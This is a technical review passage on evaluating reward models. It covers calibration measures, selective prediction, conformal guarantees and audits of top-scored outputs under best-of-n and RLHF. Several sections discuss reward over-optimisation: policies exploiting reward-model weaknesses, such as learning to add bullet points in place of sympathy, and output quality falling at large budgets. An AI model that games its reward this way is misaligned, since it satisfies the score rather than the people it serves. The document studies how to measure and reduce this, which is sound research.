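Many users want to know whether a system can keep its errors below a stated level. *LEC* (2025) describes a way to choose the threshold from a set of checked cases. A target error rate of α among accepted cases means that

$$\Pr(\text{accepted and wrong})-\alpha\,\Pr(\text{accepted})\le 0$$

The method uses the checked cases to find a threshold that meets this condition, and it corrects for the limited sample size. The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that swapping the new case with any checked case would not change the probabilities. Best-of-n winners are not exchangeable with individual answers. This fits the earlier result from Zhuang and colleagues, whose thresholds for individual answers often failed for winners.

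Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, measure how far a system misses target error rates. For each target between 5% and 30%, they choose the loosest threshold that meets it on one set of checked questions, then apply that threshold to new questions and record the error rate. Their target calibration error is the average absolute difference between the target and recorded error rates. They prefer it to ECE because a user cares about error at the chosen level of risk, not about calibration over the whole range of scores.

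One study tested four language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on general and medical questions. One of the confidence measures was semantic entropy, which is low when repeated answers to a question agree in meaning, so a model that makes the same mistake every time has an entropy of zero. With a Qwen model on general-knowledge questions, many answers, both right and wrong, had zero entropy, even though the measure's overall rank accuracy was fairly good, at 0.84.

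Ties like these limit how low the error rate can go. For example, if 12% of the zero-entropy answers are wrong, no threshold can bring the error rate below 12% unless the system rejects everything. With Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, entropy-based measures could not get the error rate down to 15% at a useful coverage, which left it well above the strictest targets. Adding a small classifier, trained on the model's internal activations to predict whether an answer was right, brought the error rate closer to those targets, but helped less on the hardest medical questions.

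Target calibration error treats being too cautious the same as being too lenient. Choosing the loosest threshold that appears to meet the target also favours thresholds that did well on the checked questions by chance, so the true error rate tends to be slightly higher than it appears. *LEC* addresses this second problem with a finite-sample correction.

### What a low ECE guarantees for decisions

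Decision theory gives ECE a stronger justification than the results so far. Suppose people treat each prediction as a true probability and choose the action with the highest expected payoff. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) considers how much their average payoff would rise if each prediction were replaced with the actual frequency of the event among cases with that prediction. The calibration decision loss (CDL) is the largest such increase over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes CDL as the payoff people lose by trusting the predictions.

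Hu and Wu show that

$$\mathrm{ECE}^2\le\mathrm{CDL}\le 2\,\mathrm{ECE}$$

The upper bound holds because an error of δ in a probability changes the expected payoff of any action by at most δ. People may overrate the action they choose by up to δ and underrate the best alternative by up to δ, so they lose at most 2δ.

Hartline and colleagues state a tighter bound of one times ECE, but their rain example contradicts it. The forecast is just above 50% on every dry day and just below 50% on every wet one, so someone who carries an umbrella whenever the chance of rain exceeds 50% is wrong every day. If the right choice pays 1 and the wrong one pays 0, this person loses the full payoff of 1, while the ECE is only about 0.50.

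ECE can also overstate the harm miscalibration does to a given decision. In an example from Hu and Wu, it rains on 20% of days with a 40% forecast and on 80% of days with a 60% forecast, so ECE is 0.2. Someone who carries an umbrella when the chance of rain exceeds 50% would still make the same choices as with correct forecasts, because each forecast is on the right side of 50%. If their threshold were 70%, trusting the forecasts would lead them to leave the umbrella at home on days when the chance of rain is actually 80%.

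The table of maths answers has an ECE of 0.0154, so its CDL is at most 0.031. A more precise formula from Hu and Wu gives a range of 0.005 to 0.010. Someone who trusts the scores therefore loses at most 1% of the maximum payoff per answer, whatever the decision. However, this guarantee applies to the population used to measure the ECE, and selecting only high-scored answers changes that population.

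Suppose a user can rely on an answer without checking it, which is worth 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, or have it checked, which is worth 0.85 either way. The user relies on answers in the top bin because they score 0.90, but only half are correct, so relying on one loses 0.35 on average compared with checking. Over all individual answers, the average loss is 0.0035, because only 1% are in the top bin. Among best-of-256 winners, 92% are in the top bin, so the average loss is 0.32.

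For those winners, the CDL is at least 0.37. The theorem still holds, because the winners' own ECE is also about 0.37. For a single prompt, selection can raise the ECE by a factor of up to n, so a CDL bound based on the original ECE must be 2n × ECE instead of 2 × ECE.

CDL also applies to decisions about one answer at a time, not to choices among several candidates. Best-of-256 succeeds on 51% of the maths problems. If it ranked answers by their bins' true success rates, it would almost always return one from the bin that is correct 68% of the time. CDL doesn't include that gain of 17 percentage points.

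### Can anyone measure decision loss from a sample?

CDL is hard to estimate because predictions often have so many decimal places that no two are the same. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which predictions are perfectly calibrated and spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. In any finite sample, each prediction almost certainly occurs only once, so its observed frequency is either 0 or 1. The sample CDL is therefore at least 1/9 however large the sample, although the true CDL is zero.

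One solution is to change how people use the predictions. They first round each prediction randomly to a point on a grid, in a way that leaves it unchanged on average, then act on the rounded value. Soft-binned CDL, or SCDL, is approximately the decision loss for these rounded predictions, with a grid spacing that balances rounding error against the measured loss. People who round this way lose at most four times the SCDL. Apart from logarithmic factors, the error in estimating SCDL shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, which is nearly the best possible rate. For a binned version of ECE with a similar guarantee, the error shrinks more slowly, in proportion to one over the cube root.

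Other work makes decision loss easier to estimate by restricting which corrections are considered. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) analyses such restricted measures, including earlier ones that allow only monotone corrections. The monotone restriction matters in the maths example because the true success rate falls from 68% to 50% at the highest scores, which no monotone correction can reproduce. In experiments by Bairaktari and colleagues, a measure limited to monotone corrections lost its correlation with the actual decision loss when the best correction wasn't monotone, while SCDL continued to track that loss.

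*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proposes rankECE, another measure that can be estimated from a sample and bounds how much miscalibration can harm decisions. Even a perfect estimate of such a measure describes only the population the sample was drawn from, so an estimate from individual answers doesn't cover answers chosen by best-of-n selection.

### Extreme outcomes and extreme scores

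Weather forecasters and insurers have a related problem with predicting extremes. A forecast of daily rainfall can be a probability distribution, and the usual test is whether the actual rainfall is below the forecast's 10th percentile on 10% of days, below its median on half of days, and so on. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) shows that forecasts can pass this test and still be wrong about extremes.

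In one of their examples, the outcome is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each forecast spreads half of its probability evenly over that range and the other half either between −1 and 0 or between 1 and 2, depending on a coin toss. The two errors cancel at every percentile, so the forecasts pass the usual test. But outcomes above 0.9 occur 10% of the time, while the forecasts give them an average probability of 30%.

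Allen and colleagues define tail calibration by two conditions, which must hold as a threshold rises towards the largest possible outcome:

- Outcomes exceed the threshold as often as the forecasts imply.
- When an outcome exceeds the threshold, the size of the excess follows the forecast distribution.

They also prove that a stronger form of ordinary calibration ensures tail calibration. This stronger form requires that whenever a forecaster issues a given distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. For yes-or-no outcomes, this is the condition E[Y|S] = S for a calibrated score.

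Training a model to forecast extremes better may make it worse overall. In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) tested three increasingly flexible kinds of model for UK wind speeds. None was calibrated for extreme winds. Penalising errors in the tail during training could improve those forecasts, but it worsened overall calibration and accuracy.

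Tail calibration concerns extreme outcomes, whereas best-of-n selects extreme scores. In the earlier Gaussian example, a check on outputs with exceptionally high true reward would find no bias, even though exceptionally high scores are twice the average true reward of the outputs that receive them. If answers are only right or wrong, scores can still be extreme, but tail calibration has no extreme outcomes to check.

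The next table lists what each measure establishes and which of the two losses it concerns.

| Measure | What it establishes | Population | Relevant loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | Average gap between score and true reward | All outputs tested | Overstatement, but only loosely for large n |
| Selective risk | Error rate at one coverage | Accepted cases | Quality loss, if compared across coverages |
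| AURC | Average selective risk, with no guarantee at any one coverage | All cases tested, with extra weight on high scores | Quality loss, loosely |
| Selective calibration error | Upper limit on average overstatement | Accepted cases, or winners at the n tested | Overstatement |
| *LEC* threshold | Error rate at or below a target | Accepted cases exchangeable with the checked ones | Overstatement of reliability |
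| Target calibration error | Average miss from the chosen error rates | Accepted test cases | Overstatement of reliability |
| CDL and SCDL | Upper limit on the payoff lost by trusting scores | All outputs tested | Overstatement |
| Tail calibration | Correct frequency and size of extreme outcomes | Cases with extreme outcomes | Neither directly |

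## Which measures have predicted downstream results in tests?

In tests so far, rank accuracy has predicted best-of-n failures about as well as a measure of the top scores has. It has been less reliable at predicting the results of reinforcement learning, which also depend on how well the reward model suits the policy. Very few studies have tested whether expected calibration error (ECE) predicts downstream results.

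### Quality loss under best-of-n

Gui and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They reused the 65 combinations of reward model and task among which they had found six failures, all on code. For each combination, they split the prompts into two halves, chose the best budget up to n = 32 on one half, and checked on the other half whether it beat n = 32. They then swapped the halves and repeated the test, for 130 tests in total. The smaller budget was clearly better in nine, meaning that the 95% confidence interval for the gain was entirely above zero. Eight of the nine involved programming and the other graduate-level science.

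They then tested how well three measures picked out those nine cases. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a measure rates a randomly chosen positive case as riskier than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. Average precision is the share of flagged cases that are positive, averaged over different thresholds. Guessing would score about 0.07 here, because only nine of the 130 cases are positive.

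| Measure | AUC | 95% interval | Average precision | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tail excess (top 4 of 32) | 0.983 | 0.954 to 0.998 | 0.825 | 0.449 to 0.973 |
| Rank accuracy | 0.972 | 0.927 to 0.995 | 0.747 | 0.337 to 0.953 |
| Spread of the top scores | 0.355 | 0.133 to 0.589 | 0.057 | 0.026 to 0.117 |

Tail excess did not clearly beat rank accuracy. Among the 1,089 possible pairings of the nine positive cases with the 121 negative ones, tail excess put about 19 in the wrong order and rank accuracy about 30. The confidence interval for the difference in AUC runs from −0.003 to 0.042, which includes zero. When the team calculated tail excess from the top two outputs instead of the top four, its AUC fell to 0.972, the same as for rank accuracy.

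The intervals for average precision are wide because failures were rare. Both halves of a combination share a reward model and a task, so the nine positive cases may come from as few as five combinations. Neither measure predicted the size of the gain well, with a rank correlation of about 0.25 for both.

Tail excess also had an advantage in this test because it is an average over the top of the response curve, which determines the best-of-n result exactly. The test therefore used an estimate from one half of the prompts to predict a closely related quantity on the other half. Rank accuracy predicted almost as well even though it covers all the outputs, probably because the reward models with bad top scores on code also ranked programs badly overall.

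High rank accuracy does not always mean that choosing the top-scored output from a larger set gives better results. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations, the worst outputs had the noisiest scores. Rank accuracy was 0.83, higher than for any reward model in their maths experiment, yet the true reward of the chosen output peaked at a set size of n = 32 and had fallen by 0.6 standard deviations by n = 512.

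The spread of the top scores predicted downstream results no better than guessing. It uses no information about true reward, so it can't separate outstanding answers from serious scoring errors.

Tail excess is more useful than rank accuracy for working out which budgets are at risk. Tail excess in the top eighth of outputs mostly reflects what happens around n = 8, and in the top 1% it reflects what happens around n = 100. Rank accuracy isn't tied to a particular n. For example, when Tulu 3 scored answers without the questions, its rank accuracy was similar on GSM8K (0.569) and MATH (0.581). But by n = 256, the accuracy of the selected answers had fallen from its peak by 0.2 percentage points on GSM8K and 6 on MATH.

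The best budget also indicates where the response curve turns downward. Across all budgets up to 256, the best n for Tulu 3 on MATH was 3 without the questions and 68 with them. These values put the turns near the 75th and 98.6th percentiles, although the decline in the second case was too small to distinguish from zero. Rescaling the scores leaves tail excess unchanged, which Gui and colleagues also count as an advantage, but it leaves rank accuracy unchanged too.

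### Quality at a fixed n

A developer choosing between reward models may care more about which one picks the best outputs than about the best budget. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether its benchmark score predicts this. The score is mostly a form of rank accuracy, with four candidates instead of two.

RewardBench 2 compared reward models' scores on its benchmark with the quality of the answers they selected in other tests. A Tulu 3 language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven other test sets, which cover maths, programming, general knowledge and following instructions. Then 113 reward models each chose the answer they scored highest for every prompt. The average quality of a reward model's choices had a correlation of 0.87 with its benchmark score. The benchmark's factual questions were the best single predictor, and its maths questions were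 a good guide to results in both maths and programming.

Older benchmarks have predicted results less well. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which scores on the original RewardBench had correlations of −0.4 to 0.4 with best-of-n results. For another benchmark, RMB, the correlations were 0 to 0.7. The survey also includes a new experiment with six reward models that score each step of a maths solution. One model had only a middling score on a benchmark for finding the first mistake in a solution, but came first in four of six tests of best-of-n and guided search.

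Some of this disagreement may come from the choice of models. The 113 models varied widely in quality, and it is easier to predict that a good reward model will beat a poor one than to rank several good ones.

The correlation of 0.87 also provides little evidence about quality loss, because it concerns the quality of the output chosen at n = 16. A reward model that does well at n = 16 could still choose worse outputs at n = 256. Malik and colleagues did not test whether benchmark scores predict such a decline.

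### Human votes after training

Testing a reward model by training a policy with it is expensive, so these studies are small. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the PPE benchmark, used each of nine reward models to train a separate copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Each reward model scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. The highest-scored response became the preferred example, and a random one of the others became the rejected example. Direct preference optimisation then trained each copy on the resulting pairs.

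The team put the trained policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. They used 12,190 votes to rate the policies, then checked which measures of the reward models had predicted the ratings.

Rank accuracy on pairs of responses that people had judged was the best predictor of downstream results. Measures of how well a reward model ranked whole language models, instead of individual responses, barely correlated with them. On problems with checkable answers, rank accuracy and AUC predicted better than three measures based on best-of-n: the highest accuracy at any n up to 32, the accuracy at n = 32, and the average shortfall from a perfect selector.

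Giving more weight to a reward model's weakest categories improved the prediction. Frick and colleagues calculated rank accuracy separately for categories such as maths, coding and hard prompts. Correlation with the ratings was highest, at 0.80, when they summarised each reward model by a score near the bottom of its range across categories. They attribute this to training being able to exploit a weakness in any category. Weakness in a category is different from errors among top scores, since a reward model can do badly on maths in general without its top scores being especially unreliable.

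The evidence has several limits. With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.80 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.96. People's votes were also the measure of success, so a reward model that shares people's taste in style would score well both on the measures being tested and in the downstream results. Direct preference optimisation used a fixed set of responses from the original model, so the policy had no chance to find new outputs that the reward model overrated. A measure of top scores should help most when the policy can find such outputs. Frick and colleagues say that their best-of-n measures may be more useful for methods with a higher risk of over-optimisation.

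Three of the reward models that failed on code in Gui and colleagues' tests were also among the nine.

| Reward model | Loss on code by n = 32 | Rating of trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2, 7 billion parameters | 17 points | 1204 |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 8 points | 1172 |
| Skywork-Llama, 8 billion | 4 points | 1176 |

The untrained model had a Chatbot Arena rating of 1178. InternLM2 had the largest loss on code of any reward model Gui and colleagues tested, but the policy trained with it ranked third of nine. Chatbot Arena users ask about many things besides code, so a failure confined to one task may have had little effect on the ratings.

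### Reward models and policies with a shared lineage

Malik and colleagues also trained policies with 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. All the policies started from the same Tulu 3 model, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Benchmark scores identified the worst reward models, but reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 produced policies of similar quality, averaging around 60.

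Some reward models with the highest benchmark scores barely improved the policy. These reward models had been built from a different model than the policy had. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct worked poorly for training Tulu 3, even though the two share a base model and differ only in their later training. Results were also worse when the reward model was trained on different kinds of prompts than the policy.

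Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with other benchmarks and with different KL penalties. They recommend using a successful reward model's recipe to train a new one from one's own policy, instead of downloading the model at the top of the leaderboard.

For each reward model, they reported the best version of the policy from any stage of training. This is sensible for someone who can test the policy regularly and stop at the right time, but it hides any later decline, so these results can't show which measures predict quality loss from too much training.

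### Accurate scores that barely differ

A reward model can also train a policy poorly because its scores are too close together. Razin and colleagues measure this spread as the variance of the scores a reward model gives to the policy's outputs for one prompt. Suppose a policy writes good and bad answers equally often. One reward model gives the good answers 0.9 and the bad ones 0.1, and another gives them 0.51 and 0.49. Both have perfect rank accuracy, but the variance is 0.16 for the first and 0.0001 for the second.

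Reinforcement learning raises the probability of outputs that score above the policy's average, and the size of each change depends on how far above the average they are. With the second reward model, every change is tiny. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise true reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

$$\left(\text{average variance of the scores}\right)^{-1/3}$$

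In the example, the variances of the two reward models differ by a factor of 1,600, so this minimum time is about 12 times as long for the second model. Best-of-n doesn't have this problem because it uses only the order of the scores.

Researchers tested the theory by training a language model (the policy) with 2.8 billion parameters, using a larger reward model as the true reward. Five smaller reward models were trained on different mixtures of the policy's own outputs and other models' outputs. A sixth ranked every output correctly but gave them all similar scores. The researchers put all the scores on a common scale before training the policy. The table shows how each measure correlated with the results after one pass through the training prompts.

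| Measure | Correlation with rise in score | Correlation with rise in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of scores | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Rank accuracy on the policy's outputs | −0.76 | −0.28 |
| Rank accuracy on other models' outputs | −0.93 | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.68 | 0.94 |

The perfectly accurate reward model that gave outputs similar scores improved the policy more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes, training on one of the imperfect reward models worked better than training on the true reward, which had lower variance. With longer training, true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and sometimes fell.

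The negative correlations make accuracy look worse than it is because they depend heavily on the sixth reward model, which the team designed to be accurate and slow. Among the other five, ranking the models by accuracy on the policy's own outputs gives the same order as ranking them by variance. The experiment shows that accuracy isn't enough, but not that developers should ignore it.

The choice of outputs for the accuracy test also matters. Of those five reward models, the one most accurate on other models' outputs (76%) was the least accurate on the policy's own (59%) and had the lowest variance. It would have ranked first on a public benchmark made of other models' outputs. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the best teacher depended on which language model was being trained. Both results fit Malik and colleagues' finding that a reward model must suit the policy.

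### Right choices for the wrong reasons

Some newer reward models write an explanation before they choose between two responses. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that two of these, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, differed by less than one percentage point in rank accuracy on three benchmarks. They then used each model to train a copy of the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on independent tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

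RRM-32B often made the right choice for a bad reason. For example, a reward model might choose a sympathetic reply to an upset user because it contains bullet points. During training, a policy could then learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy. Lai and colleagues had a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, write a reference explanation for each correct choice and check whether the reward model's explanation agreed with it. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices failed this check, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

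Researchers compared two measures across seven reward models: rank accuracy, and the share of cases in which both the choice and the explanation were right. The second measure had a correlation of 0.947 with the trained policies' average test results on HelpSteer3, compared with 0.366 for rank accuracy.

Much of that contrast comes from RRM-32B. The next table includes correlations without it, calculated from the paper's results for the other six.

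| Benchmark | Rank accuracy, all seven | Rank accuracy, without RRM-32B | Choice and explanation, all seven | Choice and explanation, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| PPE, human preferences | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

Without RRM-32B, the stricter measure still predicts better on all three benchmarks, but the gap is much smaller. RRM-32B belongs in the evidence because it is a real failure that rank accuracy missed, but one failure can't show how often rank accuracy misses such cases. Two of the seven reward models had also been trained to write explanations that agree with the references, which makes the comparison less independent. The stricter measure also works only for reward models that write explanations.

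### Calibration error as a predictor

A literature search found no study that compares ECE with a measure of the top scores on the same reward models. The argument that average calibration error is a poor guide to selected outputs therefore rests on mathematics and on studies that measured calibration before and after selection.

Thies and colleagues compared ECE with benchmark accuracy but didn't test it against best-of-n or training. *ACE-RLHF* (2025) reports ECE alongside best-of-n and PPO results for a system that gives feedback on code, but it covers only two reward models, too few to establish a correlation. Frick and colleagues included a Brier score, the average squared error of predicted probabilities, which partly measures calibration. Rank accuracy predicted downstream results better. But their Brier score assessed predictions about which language model was better overall, so the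 result is weak evidence about calibration on individual outputs.

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that adding errors to the training labels lowered, and so improved, a reward model's ECE. A model trained on unreliable labels may become less confident, and even a model that gives every output the same score can have an ECE of zero. Choosing the reward model with the lowest ECE could therefore mean choosing the one trained on the worst data.

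*SWE-RM* (2025), a paper about reward models for software engineering agents, makes a theoretical case for ECE. Reinforcement learning multiplies each output's score by the direction in parameter space that makes the output more likely. If S is the score and Y is the true reward, the average update, leaving out the KL penalty, splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[S\,\nabla\ln\pi(y)\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[Y\,\nabla\ln\pi(y)\right]+\mathbb{E}\left[(S-Y)\,\nabla\ln\pi(y)\right]$$

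The first part on the right is the update that the true reward would give, and the second is the distortion from errors in the score. *SWE-RM* argues that a higher ECE typically means more distortion and less stable training.

ECE is plausibly linked to the distortion, but only loosely. If every score is too high by 0.3, the ECE is 0.3 but the distortion averages zero, because ∇ln π(y) averages zero over the policy's outputs. Errors on rare, highly scored outputs barely affect an ECE measured before training, but the distortion they cause grows as training makes those outputs more common.

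### What has predicted overstatement

Most benchmark studies can't measure how much scores overstate true reward, because scores learned from preferences have no natural scale to compare with it. The best evidence comes from reward models that estimate the probability that an answer is correct. Zhuang and colleagues found that the scores of best-of-n winners were still overstated after recalibration on individual answers, while a formula fitted to past winners predicted the accuracy of new winners much better.

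Razin and colleagues' results partly answer this question for reinforcement learning, because they put scores and true reward on comparable scales. Score variance predicted the rise in score almost perfectly, but the rise in true reward less well. Of the four public reward models they tested, the one with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every language model. Training with it raised the score most, but because it was inaccurate, true reward did not rise to match.

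## How can errors among top scores be measured and reduced?

A developer can measure errors among top scores by labelling the outputs that best-of-n would return with their true rewards. This gives much more information per label than labelling a random sample, which contains few top-scored outputs. The remedy then depends on whether the labels show that the score is misleading, the choice of output is poor, or both.

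### Which outputs to label

Suppose a developer labels 10,000 random outputs as correct or wrong. Only about 100 of them are in the top 1% for their prompts. If roughly half of those are correct, the standard error of the success rate is √(0.25/100), or 0.05. The developer could instead run best-of-64 on 400 prompts and label only the 400 winners. The standard error is then 0.025, and the result estimates the accuracy of the outputs users would receive. The language model has to write 25,600 outputs, of which people check only 400. These figures and the others in this subsection come from standard sampling formulas, not from a published experiment.

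Even if the developer uses all the random labels, they are a poor substitute for labelled winners. Weighting each output by n uⁿ⁻¹ gives an estimate of best-of-n accuracy, but most of the weight falls on a few outputs. The average squared weight is n²/(2n − 1), so for n = 64 the 10,000 random labels give an estimate about as precise as one from 10,000 × 127/4,096, or 310, labelled winners.

Detecting a drop in quality between two budgets takes more labels. With 400 winners at n = 16 and another 400 at n = 64, the standard error of the difference is about 0.035, which is too large to reliably detect a drop of five percentage points. Using the first 16 of each set of 64 candidates as the smaller set means the same output wins at both budgets for a quarter of the prompts. This saves labels and lowers the standard error to about 0.031.

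A developer can measure errors at many budgets at once by sampling a pool of outputs for each prompt and labeling the highest-ranked ones. In a pool of 256, the top 16 include 99% of best-of-64 winners but only 41% of best-of-8 winners, so smaller budgets require labels further down the ranking.

### An audit, step by step

Gui and colleagues turn the response curve into a test that a developer can run before choosing a budget:

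1. Sample a pool of outputs for each prompt, using the language model and settings of the system under test.
2. Score the outputs and rank them within each prompt.
3. Label the outputs with their true rewards. If some outputs tie, give each of them the average true reward of the tied group.
4. Split the prompts into two halves. On the first half, average the true reward at each rank to estimate the response curve, and calculate tail excess from its top ranks.
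5. If tail excess is negative, choose the budget with the highest estimated true reward. Otherwise keep the full budget.
6. On the second half, measure how much the chosen budget gains over the full one. Then swap the halves and repeat.

The second half matters because the budget that looks best on the first half probably leads partly by chance, an effect called the optimizer's curse.

The rule in step 5 can miss a serious decline. In the invented table of maths answers, tail excess is positive, so a developer following the rule would keep the full budget even though best-of-256 is correct 13 percentage points less often than best-of-17. A developer who has already estimated true reward at every budget can compare those estimates directly and use the second half of the prompts to check any apparent decline.

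Gui and colleagues also suggest plotting the logarithm of the share of wrong outputs that score above each threshold, which may show what kind of noise the scores contain. If the noise is independent of quality, a curve that keeps getting steeper suggests Gaussian noise, a straight line suggests Laplace noise, and a curve that flattens suggests heavy tails. They didn't try this on the public PPE data, where each prompt had only 32 outputs.

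### Larger budgets and changing policies

A pool of 256 outputs can't show how best-of-1,000 would perform. Only its top-ranked output represents the range above roughly the 99.6th percentile, where the response curve could rise or fall sharply.

Reading the top outputs can reveal a fault that has little effect on accuracy. Suppose one output in 10,000 has a fault that earns it the highest score. With 500 pools of 256 outputs, the fault lowers best-of-256 accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points, which is easy to mistake for noise. But someone who read the top output from each pool would see the fault about 13 times.

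An audit also applies only to the language model that wrote the outputs. Reinforcement learning changes that model at every step, so labels on the original model's outputs soon become less useful. For example, if scores are uniformly distributed and the ideal KL-penalised policy is 10 nats from the original model, its average squared importance weight is about 30,000. At that distance, 10,000 labels on the original model's outputs are worth about a third of one label on the new policy's outputs. A trained policy may also write outputs that the original model would almost never produce.

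Labelling new outputs as training proceeds is simpler. With 400 labels on the current policy's outputs, a developer can estimate its success rate at any checkpoint with a standard error of at most 0.025. Labelling outputs whose scores have recently risen can reveal a problem sooner, as Mahmoud and colleagues found when they examined newly credited rubric criteria every 25 steps. If the developer keeps the checkpoint with the best measured result, that result probably overstates the checkpoint's success rate, and a fair estimate requires labelling its outputs on new prompts.

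### Conformal guarantees for selected cases

Conformal prediction uses labelled cases to calculate a range of plausible outcomes for a new case. Suppose a reward model predicts essay grades, and about 95% of its predictions for labelled essays are within 0.8 points of the true grade. The conformal range for a new essay is its predicted grade plus or minus 0.8, with a small correction for sample size. The range contains the true grade at least 95% of the time if the new essay is exchangeable with the labelled ones.

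That guarantee applies to a randomly drawn essay, not to one picked for its high score. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) cites an analysis of drug candidates where the ranges were supposed to miss the truth 1% of the time, but the method was wrong for more than 30% of the candidates it declared active.

One solution is to use only labelled cases that would also have been selected. Each selected case is hypothetically swapped with each labelled case in turn. If the selection rule would then select the labelled case, that case joins a reference set. When the rule picks the K highest-scored new cases, the reference set is the labelled cases that score above the cutoff. The range is calculated from the errors in the reference set alone, and it contains the truth at least 95% of the time among selected cases.

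The proof assumes that the labelled and new cases are exchangeable before selection, and that the selection rule ignores the order of the labelled cases. A useful range also requires many labels, because a 95% range based on fewer than 19 reference cases includes every possible outcome. If the rule selects the top 1%, a developer would need about 1,900 randomly sampled labelled cases to expect 19 above the cutoff.

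The developer should treat each prompt as one case and label its best-of-n winner, because winners aren't exchangeable with individual answers. Ordinary conformal prediction then works if past and new prompts come from the same source and the system hasn't changed, since past winners are then exchangeable with new ones. Jin and Ren's method is useful if the developer also selects among the winners, for example by publishing the ten highest-scored winners from 1,000 prompts.

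A range says little when an answer can only be right or wrong, since it often includes both possibilities. For such answers, *LEC* limits the error rate instead. If k labelled answers pass a confidence threshold, e of them are wrong and the target error rate is α, the method allows that threshold when

$$e-\alpha k\le -1$$

With a 5% error target, the method permits no errors among 20 accepted answers and at most 19 among 400. It uses the loosest threshold that meets this limit, and rejects every answer if no threshold does.

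Exchangeability alone is not enough for the guarantee, although *LEC* presents it as sufficient. Suppose 10% of answers are wrong and confidence is unrelated to correctness, so no threshold can achieve a target error rate of 5%. There is still a 12% chance that the 20 most confident labelled answers are all correct, in which case the method accepts some new answers. Those answers are wrong 10% of the time, twice the target. The rule is therefore safe only when there is other evidence that the target is achievable.

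In published tests, the method stayed close to its targets. With a 10% target on general-knowledge questions, a Qwen model's accepted answers were wrong 9.9% of the time, averaged over 500 random splits of the data. A more cautious method based on exact binomial confidence bounds had an error rate of 8.8% but accepted 52% of the correct answers, compared with 60% for *LEC*. Being more cautious also requires more labels. To be 95% confident that the error rate at one threshold chosen in advance is below 5%, a developer needs 59 accepted answers with no errors, rather than 20.

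*LEC* also covers systems that send a question to a second model when the first model's answer is too uncertain. With a target error rate of 5%, the system accepted 20% of questions using a small Qwen model alone and 34% with a larger Llama model as backup. Choosing the two models' thresholds separately pushed the error rate above the target, so they had to be chosen together. This may be another selection effect, since the second model receives only the questions on which the first was uncertain.

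### Remedies that correct the score but not the choice

Conformal ranges help the user judge how far to trust an output, but they don't change which one best-of-n returns. Recalibration on past winners with an order-preserving map also leaves the selection unchanged, as does Bayesian shrinkage that reduces every score by the same factor. A confidence threshold can withhold the winner but doesn't replace it with a better candidate.

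These remedies suit a reward model whose top-scored outputs are the best but whose scores are too high. If the response curve turns downward, the remedies can make the reported score accurate, but the selected output is still a poor choice. Correcting the choice requires weaker selection or a different ranking. For example, refining a rubric can change the ranking by adding criteria that distinguish between strong outputs.

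### Smaller budgets and softer selection

The simplest way to weaken selection is to cap the budget n, the number of outputs the reward model chooses from. Across 65 combinations of reward model and task, setting the cap with Gui and colleagues' audit raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 percentage points compared with always using n = 32. Practically all of that gain came from the six combinations with negative tail excess, where accuracy rose by an average of 9.2 points. For four of those six, the best budget was n = 1, which means not using the reward model for that task.

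Softened best-of-n chooses at random among all the candidates, favouring higher scores. In the version Gui and colleagues tested, a candidate's probability is proportional to e^(bu), where u is the quantile of its score within the pool. With b = 0 every candidate has an equal chance, and a very large b gives ordinary best-of-n. They chose b on one half of the prompts and tested it on the other.

| Method | Average gain, all 65 | Average gain, six with negative tail excess |
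|---|---|---|
| Budget cap | 0.0085 | 0.0924 |
| Softened best-of-n | 0.0068 | 0.0916 |

The difference between the methods across all 65 combinations is too small to distinguish from zero. The averages imply that softening lowered performance by about 0.2 points on the other 59 combinations, where the audit mostly left the budget unchanged. A cap also saves computing time, because the language model writes fewer candidates.

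Neither method can remove a bad group from the top of the ranking. In the invented table of maths answers, the best cap and the best softened selection from a very large pool both give 64% accuracy, while always choosing from the second-highest bin would give 68%. Weaker selection avoids some of the faulty top answers but also takes more answers from lower bins.

HedgeTune, the algorithm from Khalaf and colleagues, calculates how strong selection should be. It needs a sample of outputs with both scores and true rewards, and converts the scores to quantiles. For best-of-n, it then solves

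$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\,(1+n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du=0$$

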